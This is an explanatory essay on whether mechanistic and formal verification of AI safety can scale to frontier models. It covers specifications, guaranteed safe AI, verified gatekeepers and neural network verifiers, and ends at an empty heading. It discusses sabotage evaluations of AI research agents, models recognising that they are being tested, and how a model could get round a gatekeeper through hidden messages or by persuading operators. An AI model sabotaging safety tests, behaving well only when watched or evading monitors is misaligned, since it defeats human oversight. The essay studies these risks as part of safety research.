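# Whether mechanistic verification of AI safety can scale to frontier models, and what to assume if it cannot

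## What mechanistic verification means

Mechanistic verification means trying to establish that an AI model has a given safety property by reasoning from the numbers inside the model and the computation it performs with them. The usual way to check a model is instead to run it on chosen inputs and judge what it does. Mechanistic verification already works for some simple properties of small neural networks. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that techniques for proving or numerically bounding behaviour cannot yet give strong assurance about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

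### How a language model computes

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each made of many small units called neurons. Each layer combines the incoming numbers using other numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, which then stay fixed. The intermediate results, called activations, change with each input. Most current models are transformers, a design in which a step called attention lets the numbers for one token draw on those for other tokens. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

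A training algorithm, not a person, sets a model's weights. It compares the model's output with the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In the process the model acquires features, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as patterns that the model has discovered automatically. In an image model, early layers may detect edges and later layers faces. A feature in a language model might correspond to Texas, or to smallness. Features seldom correspond to single neurons, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Developers design the training process, but as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out, they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

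Those mechanisms can be odd. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens inside one of the company's own Claude models as it adds 36 and 59. Two paths run in parallel, one computing the answer's rough size and the other its last digit. No programmer wrote either path. When someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one, so its own account is not a reliable guide to the computation.

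### Safety properties

A safety property is a claim about a whole set of inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the property holds for a network f if ψ(f(x)) is true for every x in X, where X is the set of inputs under consideration and ψ is a condition on the output. A single counterexample in X refutes the property. A test checks the condition for only one x.

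Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. A network is locally robust around an image it classifies correctly if it assigns the same class to every image within a small distance ε of that image. Even this modest requirement covers far more images than anyone could test one by one.

For a system that answers many requests, it is often more natural to bound the failure rate by claiming that, on inputs drawn from some distribution D, the probability of a specified harmful output is at most δ. Even a rate of one in a million means about a hundred failures a day if the system handles a hundred million requests daily. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on mechanistic explanations of neural networks, has treated catastrophic risk this way. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a toy scenario in which an AI engineering assistant has a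 small probability of causing a catastrophe, and discusses ways to estimate that probability without first finding an input that triggers it.

### Four ways to look for sabotage

For example, the property "this model never helps to sabotage its own safety tests" matters in practice because, as Bengio and colleagues report, developers now use their own models to build new models and to automate safety evaluation.

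Behavioural testing puts the model in situations where it could commit sabotage and records what it does. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute came close to testing exactly this property. They gave four Claude models the role of research agent inside a frontier AI company. In one evaluation, the models had openings to undermine safety research. In another, the researchers gave them a record of earlier steps that had already begun to undermine it, to see whether they would continue. They found no unprompted sabotage in any of the four.

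This is real evidence, and better than an argument from first principles about whether the models would misbehave, but it covers only the scenarios the researchers ran. If a thousand independent tests turn up no failure, we can rule out (at 95% confidence) only failure rates above about 0.3%, and only for inputs like those in the tests. Models can also tell when they are being tested, so a model that behaved well only during tests might pass. In related work, the UK AI Security Institute made its test environment much harder to distinguish from normal use, but models prompted to judge could still reliably separate alignment evaluations from harmless everyday tasks.

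Monitoring happens later, while the model is in use. A monitor may be a filter, an event log or an anomaly detector, and it may read the model's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or activations. In the sabotage case, it might detect and block a command that would delete test results. Monitoring has the advantage of covering the inputs the model actually receives, including those no tester thought of. But it gives no information about future inputs, and an adversary can sometimes evade it.

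Interpretability means finding out what the internal parts of a model do. Researchers often use a replacement network, a simpler imitation of part of the model. In the best demonstrations, they intervene on the model as well as observe it. When Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active as it worked out the answer, "Austin". When the researchers swapped in the features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". To study sabotage in the same way, researchers would look for features that become active when the model sets out to undermine a test, suppress them, and see whether the behaviour stops. But similar activity may well appear when the model reads somebody else's description of sabotage. Sharkey and colleagues warn that it may be hard to distinguish features that merely recognise deception from mechanisms that cause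 it.

Verification has to get from facts about the parts to the claim itself: no input in the set leads to sabotage, or inputs do so at most at the stated rate. Finding a "sabotage feature" and seeing it stay silent on ten thousand prompts would fall short, because the next prompt might activate it, or the model might have another route to the same act. (Some authors use the word more broadly. For Bengio and colleagues, verification is any assessment of whether a system meets its specification, and it includes red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its faults.)

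ARC's rule of thumb is that a mechanistic method never assumes that a model's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. The same rule applies to the model's parts, so if two neurons rise and fall together on 100 sampled inputs, the method cannot assume that they always do. Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) shows how far current practice is from meeting this standard. Researchers can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves random mathematics problems by testing it on a batch of them, but nobody can predict the success rate by analysing how the model works.

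Verification in this sense does not require people to understand the model. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation could be good enough to support verification even if it were as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, provided it is in a formal language that a computer can use. An account of one circuit may help people understand it without verifying anything.

### Proofs, estimates and observations

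Results about a model's internals differ in strength. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates this with a simple circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit outputs TRUE on every input one tries.

With eight inputs, one could check all 256 cases, but one can also look at the wiring. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa, and the NOT gates follow a matching pattern. The bottom half therefore computes the exact negation of the top half, and "A or not A" is always true. This proof covers all 256 cases without running any of them, and no later discovery can overturn it.

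Now suppose that someone has noticed only the final OR gate. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the best guess for the circuit is 75%. Taking the arrangement of the NOT gates into account raises the guess to about 78%. Both estimates assume that the rest of the circuit has no special structure, and both are far from the true figure of 100%. ARC calls such reasoning defeasible, meaning that the conclusion may change if someone points out more structure. An estimate of a model's failure rate derived from its weights is also defeasible. It may come with a stated error that is accurate for typical networks, but that error is not a bound unless someone has proved it for the network in question.

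A suggestive observation is weaker still. In one image-recognition network, the weights between an early curve-detecting neuron and a later one make it look as though the early neuron drives the later one. It probably does, but another neuron could cancel the effect, and those weights alone would not reveal it. Much of what interpretability research has found in large language models is suggestive in the same way. Anthropic acknowledges that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Such observations can be more useful for refuting a safety claim than for supporting one, because finding a mechanism for sabotage and then an input that triggers it disproves the claim, while searching and finding nothing is much less conclusive.

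### The model and the system around it

A deployed model usually comes with instructions, tools, access to files, the software that connects these (often called scaffolding), and sometimes other models. Bengio and colleagues note that AI agents often comply more readily with harmful requests than the same model does as a chatbot. A proof that a model never commits sabotage in conversation would therefore not apply to the same model with access to a command line, unless the proof covered everything the tools might send back. Even then, tests could fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a faulty script that overwrites the results.

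Engineers can also prove things about the surrounding system while treating the model as a black box. For example, they might prove that the account under which the model runs has no permission to alter the test records. That guarantee would hold whatever the weights contained, as long as the software and hardware behaved as the proof assumes. Such guarantees are useful, and for some risks they may be the most practical ones available, but they are not mechanistic verification. This one also rules out only one way for a problem to go undetected, since a model that cannot alter the records could still write a test that misses the problem. A proof that ruled out every way would need a mathematical description of the model's environment, and Sharkey and colleagues doubt that such a description is always possible.

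### What "scale" could mean

The most familiar sense of scale is size. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), going beyond a few million neurons remains a challenge for formal verification. *Returning to ARC* describes models with trillions of parameters, meaning the weights and a few similar numbers. Each neuron has many weights, so the two figures can't be compared directly, but the gap is still large.

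Scale can also refer to the range of inputs or the complexity of the property being verified. A robustness proof covers every input within a short distance of one example. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^50 possible ten-token prompts, and agents routinely read thousands of tokens. The property that an input's class stays the same can be written as a line of algebra, but "the model does not help with sabotage" involves intentions and consequences, may play out over hundreds of steps, and has no agreed formula.

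The remaining sense concerns time. A proof about one set of weights does not automatically apply to the next, so if verification takes longer than the interval between releases, the developer will have replaced the model before the work is finished. Even behavioural tests need continual updating. The UK AI Security Institute improved and expanded its sabotage evaluations after an earlier round, then ran them on pre-release versions of two newer Claude models.

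A method can scale well in some of these senses and badly in others, so when someone claims that a method scales, it is worth asking which sense they mean. Behavioural testing works on a model of any size and can be adapted to the next release with moderate effort, but it covers a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Robustness verifiers cover infinitely many inputs at once, but only for small networks and one narrow property. Anthropic's tracing worked on a commercial model, though understanding what it showed for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

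### A technical question and a decision

Whether mechanistic verification can scale to frontier models is a technical question. A full answer would need a method that scales in all four directions together. It would have to scale far enough to support claims such as "this model contains no mechanism for deliberate misbehaviour", which some developers once hoped to make. The question may stay open for years, and researchers can reasonably decline to guess the answer.

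Policymakers and developers have to decide what to assume before anyone knows whether mechanistic verification can scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the policymakers' position an "evidence dilemma", because those who act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. A regulator who sets no rule has in practice accepted whatever developers choose to do. Similarly, developers who let a model help run its own safety evaluations are already acting on some assumption about sabotage, whether or not they have written it down. Answering the technical question would not settle the decision, since limited evidence may be enough for a low-stakes use, and even a complete proof about a model would leave open what the surrounding system might do.

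## Which safety properties can be stated exactly

Before anyone can prove that a model is safe, someone has to define "safe" in a form that a computer can check. This definition, called the specification, states the exact property and the conditions under which it must hold. If the specification is wrong, even a flawless proof is little evidence that the model is safe.

Specifications can be wrong even for tiny programs. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a program that should find the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification requiring that everything in the result appear in both lists and that nothing in the result appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it "strong". But a program that always returns an empty list meets both requirements, because the specification doesn't require the result to include the shared elements. Automated testing exposed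 the gap. One such test alters correct answers and checks whether the specification rejects the altered versions.

That kind of test needs a supply of answers that someone has judged correct. Lahiri argues that only the user can judge them, since only the user knows what the program was for. With a frontier model, it is unclear who the user is, because a safety property is supposed to protect people who have never used the model.

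### Five properties, from easy to hard

Suppose a small network reads a patient's glucose level and recommends a dose of insulin. The property "the dose stays between 0 and 10 units" can be stated exactly using the set of readings the sensor can produce and the two dose limits. Existing verifiers can check properties of this form on small networks by computing bounds on each layer's output. They cannot determine whether 10 units is safe for this patient or whether the sensor works. An exact property can also be irrelevant to safety. For example, a language model's next-token probabilities always lie between 0 and 1 because the last step of the computation forces them to, whether or not the model is safe.

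"The surrounding code has no memory errors" is a property of ordinary software. In a buffer overflow, the best-known memory error, a program writes past the end of the space reserved for some data. The rules of the programming language define exactly when this happens, so the specification doesn't need to describe the outside world, only to assume that the hardware works. That assumption can fail. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) mentions that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the underlying hardware.

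A property is much harder to state exactly when it involves somebody else's software. In the discussion under Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), one commenter grants that a program could carry a proof that it has no buffer overflows, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. The commenter then asks how anyone would specify that the program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. The specification would have to include every way in which anything outside the program can break.

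"The model never emits a listed string" can be stated exactly. The inputs are all prompts up to the maximum length, and the list might contain passwords or the genetic sequences of known pathogens. For a language model on its own, however, the property is usually false. The model gives almost every token a probability above zero, so if the software may pick any of them, almost any string will come out eventually. Alternatives are to bound the probability or to add a filter that blocks listed strings. Such a filter takes a few lines of code and is easy to prove correct, but the same content can still get out in translation, in a simple cipher, or split across two conversations. The list is a proxy for the harm people want to prevent, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such proxies can track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it when a capable system optimises against them.

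People might want to verify that "the model gives no useful help with a weapon". "Weapon", "help" and "useful" all need definitions, and "useful" depends on who is asking. A paragraph about growing bacteria may teach a microbiologist nothing and yet supply the one step that an amateur was missing. Several answers, each harmless, may add up to a recipe. The specification therefore has to connect the model's text to what later happens in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish claims about inputs and outputs from claims about inputs and outcomes, and this is a claim about outcomes. They add that "harm" is vague, so people who knew all the facts would still disagree about some cases. A developer could forbid the whole topic instead, but the model would then refuse a lot of legitimate biology, and somebody would still have to define the topic.

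The last candidate is "the model does not deceive". To deceive people is, roughly, to try to make them believe something one thinks is false. A specification would therefore need to refer to the model's beliefs and aims, and checking its statements against the facts would not be enough. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context. Conversely, Claude's false account of how it had added two numbers was a mistake and not a deception if Claude had no access to its real method. The model's beliefs and aims, if it has them, are inside the model, so evidence from the weights and activations ought to help most here. But nobody has yet defined a belief in terms of weights and activations precisely enough to use in a theorem.

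These difficulties would remain even if verifiers could handle frontier models with a trillion parameters, because there would still be no formula for deception to check.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 that includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose to deal with outcomes by putting the relevant part of the world into the mathematics. They call the resulting family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI". It has three components:

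- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in the terms of the world model;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

Each component can be more or less rigorous. A world model might be a black-box simulator, which gives little assurance, or a set of causal models that human experts have fully audited. Specifications range from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in all contexts. The listed string would be at level 3, which covers hand-written specifications of limited properties. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. Ordinary test suites are at level 2, and the group thinks strong guarantees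 need at least level 8.

The world model does not have to predict everything. Human behaviour, for example, is too complex to predict accurately with a model that people can also understand, so the world model can allow each person a range of behaviours. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds for every behaviour in that range.

A safety guarantee can also account for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the guaranteed probability of safety for a thousand-step plan is only about 37%. Long plans therefore need either an extremely accurate model or frequent rechecking.

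Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that no world model will be good enough by arguing that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because people can inspect and correct a written assumption, though the assumption may still be false.

A guaranteed safe system could have a black box at its centre, as long as the verifier can show that each output is acceptable. The guarantee would then not depend on mechanistic verification.

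### Replacing the network with code

An earlier proposal, *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), gives mechanistic work a much larger role. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are powerful because of how well they learn, and that once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary software could run it just as efficiently. They would train a network, use automated interpretability tools to extract what it has learned, rewrite that as conventional code, prove that the code meets a specification, and use the code in place of the network. Computer chips would run only programs that came with a valid proof.

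Finding a proof means searching an enormous space, but checking one takes little computation, so people would not need to trust the AI that found it. The checker for one widely used system is only 300 lines long. Humans would still write the specification, with AI assistance. Tegmark and Omohundro leave "don't drive humanity extinct" for later and suggest starting with properties such as "nobody can log in without valid credentials".

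They also argue that only proof can guarantee control. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. This is right in principle, but in practice the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find. The argument also applies only to the property as written, so an adversary can still do any harm that the specification leaves out.

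The extraction step has worked on toy problems. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned the network into Python code, and the researchers proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Addition is close to the most favourable case, because it has a short algorithm and everyone agrees on the right answer. Most of what a language model does probably has no short program. Tegmark and Omohundro write that the inner workings of language models "appear far too messy" for easy formal verification, which is why they want to replace the networks.

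### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the onboard software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Their proofs did not cover the physical landing, and a defective transistor could still have ended the mission. Dickson cites an analysis in which programming faults make up about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk in place.

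Harm to living things is even harder to specify exactly. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines that run only with a proof of safety. Dickson replies that the only precise way to predict what a new virus would do to people is to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the frontier of the field simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also require measuring the body's starting state. Even with a valid proof, a customer would still have to confirm that the physical machine matched the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits.

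Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers these points in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She mainly argues that a world model has to be correct but need not be exact. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it includes everything that could happen and perhaps some things that could not.

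Applied to viruses, this means comparing each protein that the virus can make with each protein on the surface of human cells, rather than simulating a body. If no pair would let the virus in, the virus cannot infect people. Blocking every virus that has such a pair would also block some useful gene therapies.

The example makes the problem smaller but leaves much of it unsolved. Ammann concedes that her wider scheme for biological defence, which builds on this check, is beyond current capabilities. A sequence could also do harm without infecting anyone in the usual way. Dickson raises the case of somebody inserting one directly into human DNA. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds stresses how much of human biology is unknown, including what a large share of our RNA does. A model can only overapproximate the mechanisms that somebody has thought to include.

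A more modest version comes from Dalrymple and colleagues, who, according to a commenter on Dickson's essay, had suggested synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. As with the listed string, this property can be stated exactly. It is well worth having, but it does not protect against pathogens that are not on the list.

Dickson also reads the advocates as promising failure rates of 0%. Ammann denies this, and the definition in the 2024 paper supports her because it allows a bound such as "at most a 1% chance". Dickson's reading fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they write about systems that provably cannot cause harm.

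The remaining dispute is about how much AI will help. Dickson expected it to help with finding proofs but much less with modelling and specification, where he thought major help would come only with superintelligence. In reply, Omohundro cited a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and that has happened. But Dickson had already conceded that AI would help with proofs, and the faster it gets at them, the more verification depends on modelling and specification. Ammann expects AI to help there too, by suggesting pieces of a model and producing surprising counterexamples, while people keep the final say. That seems plausible for a power grid, where engineers know what failure looks like, but it is harder to see how it would work for deception.

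The two sides are closer on chatbots than they appear. Ammann does not think guaranteed safe AI is a promising route to safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She recommends it for areas with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Her concession matters more than the remaining disagreements because most people use frontier models as chatbots.

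### A verified gate around an unverified model

The proposed workaround is to leave the frontier model unverified and verify something small that stands between it and the world. Suppose a model schedules power stations. It sends each proposed schedule to a gatekeeper, a simple program that checks whether every power line would stay within its capacity at every level of demand in the forecast range. If the check succeeds, the schedule goes ahead. Otherwise, a cruder but trusted backup controller takes over. A monitor also compares the real grid with the world model and switches to the backup if the two diverge.

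In one design that Ammann describes, a gatekeeper with a good backup only has to show that the backup could still bring the system back to safety after the next couple of steps, rather than that the model's plan is safe indefinitely. This also limits the damage from errors that build up over a long plan.

The guarantee is conditional on the world model, and the monitor is there to detect when that condition fails. This answers a sceptic in the comments on Ammann's post, who objects that nobody with a real guarantee would need a monitor. The sceptic also objects, with more force, that nobody can build overapproximations that are both sound and tight enough to be useful. If the model of the grid allows too many things that could never happen, the gatekeeper will reject every schedule.

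Where the approach works, it enforces a stated limit at a particular interface. This guarantee, like the proof that a model's account cannot alter test records, does not depend on the weights, so the developer can keep the gatekeeper when it releases a new, larger model. This is a large advantage over verifying the model itself.

The gate does not protect against harm that the specification omits or harm that bypasses the gate. A schedule could respect every limit and still carry a hidden message in its choices. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one, so that the model can only give it or decline. Few practical tasks have only one acceptable answer, but she also suggests a looser version that limits how much information the choice can carry. A model might also persuade a human operator to switch off the gatekeeper. A commenter on Ammann's reply asks how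 anyone would specify that an AI does not exploit human psychology, and how much valuable work would be left if AI did only the tasks for which such proofs are possible.

Even a perfect gatekeeper has no effect on models that people use without one. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software, but argues that building it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

### Safeguarded AI

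Safeguarded AI, the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, has already run into that difficulty. It is a £59 million programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and began in 2024 under Dalrymple. It aimed to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work behind a gatekeeper, in the hope that this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only in that way.

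In November 2025 ARIA dropped the part of the programme that would have paid £18 million for specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann has since become director, and the revised plan from May, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that events have disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

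The programme now builds open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified software and hardware designs, and it applies them first to cybersecurity. An earlier American military research programme provides a good precedent. Its verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. The proofs took enormous human effort, which AI might now reduce. As of December 2026, ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA's own staff treat it as still an open question whether the methods can secure industrial software at a useful scale and speed.

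Success would make it harder for an AI system, or a person using one, to break into important computers. It would not show that a frontier model refuses to help with a weapon or tells the truth. The specification problem remains even for ordinary software. As proofs become easy to produce, Ammann writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people will have to check those. The programme is therefore spending part of its money on tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions before they sign off on a specification.

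## Proving properties of a neural network

Once people agree on a specification, someone still has to prove that the network meets it. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026), a verifier should answer "no" if any allowed input leads to an unsafe output, and "yes" otherwise.

A verifier can show that a property fails by supplying an input that violates it, which anyone can check by running the network on that input. To prove that the property holds, the verifier has to cover every allowed input. There are usually infinitely many, so it must reason about whole sets of inputs at once.

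### Pushing a set of inputs through the network

The simplest method uses intervals. The verifier starts with the lowest and highest value each input can take, then calculates the lowest and highest value of each neuron, layer by layer, up to the output. Most networks that verifiers handle use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If a ReLU's input lies between −2 and 3, its output lies between 0 and 3.

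If the final interval contains only safe values, the proof is complete, because each step can overestimate the set of possible values but never miss one. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states the principle that if the overapproximation satisfies a property, the true network must satisfy it too. An unsafe value in the final interval does not prove that the network is unsafe, because loose bounds can include values the network cannot produce.

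The interval method can give loose bounds because it does not track dependencies between neurons. For example, suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, and two neurons that each compute ReLU(x). Its output is the first neuron minus the second. Both neurons depend on the same x and are always equal, so the true output is always 0. But the interval method uses only the range of each neuron, [0, 1]. It therefore includes the impossible case where one neuron is 0 and the other is 1, and gives an output range of [−1, 1].

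One remedy is to split the input range. If x lies in [0, 0.5], both neurons lie in [0, 0.5]. If x lies in [0.5, 1], both neurons lie in [0.5, 1]. Either way, their difference lies in [−0.5, 0.5], which halves the verifier's error but doubles its work. With a hundred equal pieces, the bound on the difference would narrow to [−0.01, 0.01].

Splitting the input range takes little computation with one input, but halving the range of each of d inputs produces 2^d cases. Five inputs give 32 cases. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so halving each range once gives about 10^925 cases.

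A better remedy is to keep track of how each value depends on the input. A zonotope is a set described by a centre plus multiples of some shared variables, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. In the example, x becomes 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is one of these variables. Since x is never negative, ReLU doesn't change it, so both neurons equal 0.5 + 0.5e. Subtracting one from the other gives exactly 0, without any splitting. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes zonotopes as a good compromise between efficiency and expressive power.

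The difficulty returns when the input to a ReLU can be positive or negative. Suppose that x ranges from −1 to 1 instead. The graph of ReLU now has a kink in the middle, which a zonotope cannot represent exactly, so the verifier encloses the graph in a slanted band between the lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. Each neuron gets a new variable for its position within the band. The verifier treats the two new variables as unrelated and computes an output range of [−0.5, 0.5], which is narrower than the range from intervals but still too wide. If the verifier splits the problem at x = 0, each half contains only a straight piece of the graph, and the answer is exactly 0 again.

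Leading verifiers combine the two remedies in a procedure called branch and bound. They first compute bounds that keep track of dependencies. If the bounds are too loose, they pick a neuron whose sign is undecided, treat "positive" and "negative" as separate cases, and compute new bounds for each. Good bounds can settle an enormous number of cases at once, but in the worst case n undecided neurons lead to 2^n cases. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this family "can make stupid mistakes" because of severe overapproximation, but that they work well in practice.

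### How hard the problem can get

Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite this result to explain why verifiers for larger networks are sound but incomplete. Such a verifier never proves a false property, but it may fail to prove a true one.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found. Here the solution is a counterexample. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, including satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true.

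A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows the connection by turning logical formulas into networks. Suppose a formula includes the condition "A or not B or C", and the inputs a, b and c are 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition fails only when B is true and A and C are false. A neuron that computes ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 in that case and 0 for the other seven combinations. The network has one such neuron for each condition, and their sum is 0 exactly when the formula is true. A few more neurons check that each input is 0 or 1, not a value in between. Asking whether the network can produce a certain output is then the same as asking whether the formula can be true.

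A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore also quickly solve every logical formula, along with thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no such verifier exists.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that any particular trained network is hard to verify, or that it is easy. The difficulty depends on how many neurons stay undecided and how well the bounds deal with them. Even the networks built from formulas are not always hard. The competition used 100 of them, built from formulas with up to 100 variables, and four of the verifiers solved all 100. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible assignments, so the verifiers could not have tried them one by one.

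A counterexample to a property is always short, since it is just one input, but a proof that no counterexample exists can be much longer. If NP differs from co-NP, as most complexity theorists also believe, then in any proof system some networks will have true properties with no short proof for a mathematician or AI to find. "Short" here means that the proof's length grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. This too is a worst-case result, and nobody knows how often it applies to trained networks.

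### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The competition gives the best picture of current practice. In July 2026 its organisers ran 13 verifiers on standard cloud machines, with a time limit for each question. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples.

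| Network | Parameters | Question | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Does the advice obey given rules? | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Does the class stay the same near a given sentence? | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Does the class survive small changes to chosen pixels? | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Does the class survive a tiny change to every pixel? | 123 of 200 |

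Verifying the aircraft networks has become much faster. There are 45 of them, each with 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. When researchers first verified the networks' properties, a single property could take days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes each.

VGG-16 is a well-known image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the 18 questions are easier than its size suggests because they allow only one pixel of the image to change. Such a small change cannot switch most neurons between positive and negative, so the verifier has few cases to consider.

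The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, and the winner still failed on 77 of the 200 questions. The designers had already made these networks unusually shallow and narrow, with two or three layers, and had replaced one standard component to help the verifiers. Attention is difficult for verifiers because it multiplies activations by one another, and simple bounds on a product of two uncertain numbers are loose. (The designers had also removed the questions that a basic method could settle, so 123 out of 200 understates how often the winner would succeed on ordinary images.)

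Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. But the designers had removed nearly all the questions with known counterexamples, so a program that answered "yes" to everything could score well on this set. Ladner and colleagues warn that the set may fail to expose unsound verifiers. The organisers penalised ACT for ten answers elsewhere in the competition.

Of the networks in the main track, the sentence classifiers are the closest to a chatbot. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other sorts medical queries. Each has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. A separate language model first turns the sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a box in that 30-dimensional space that contains various rewordings of the sentence. The proof covers every point in the box but not the language model that produced the numbers, and a rewording that nobody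 thought of may fall outside the box. Of the 1,080 properties, 662 were false.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, applying bounds to GPT-2 small, a complete language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. They asked, among other things, whether an attention head keeps giving the most weight to the same token when the numbers representing the input tokens change slightly. Of the methods they compared, only theirs could certify this in more than 40% of cases in the model's second layer.

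That is a notable result for a pretrained language model, but it has two weaknesses. First, even a change of 0.002 in each number is only about 7% of the change needed to reach the nearest different token, so the region around a prompt contains no other prompt that a user could type. Second, certificates for anything beyond the first layer are not strict proofs, because they depend on an estimate of how far the network departs from a straight-line approximation. Zhang and colleagues obtained this estimate by sampling, then doubled it for safety. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, which is reassuring, but the estimate still relies on unsampled points behaving much like the sampled ones. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, each sample took about 45 minutes.

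Ladner and Althoff also worked with GPT-2 and similar models. They certified how closely simpler replacement networks match individual layers, and they confirm that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. A frontier model is thousands of times larger than GPT-2 small, and its prompts can vary in far more than the third decimal place of a few numbers.

### Whether to believe the verifier

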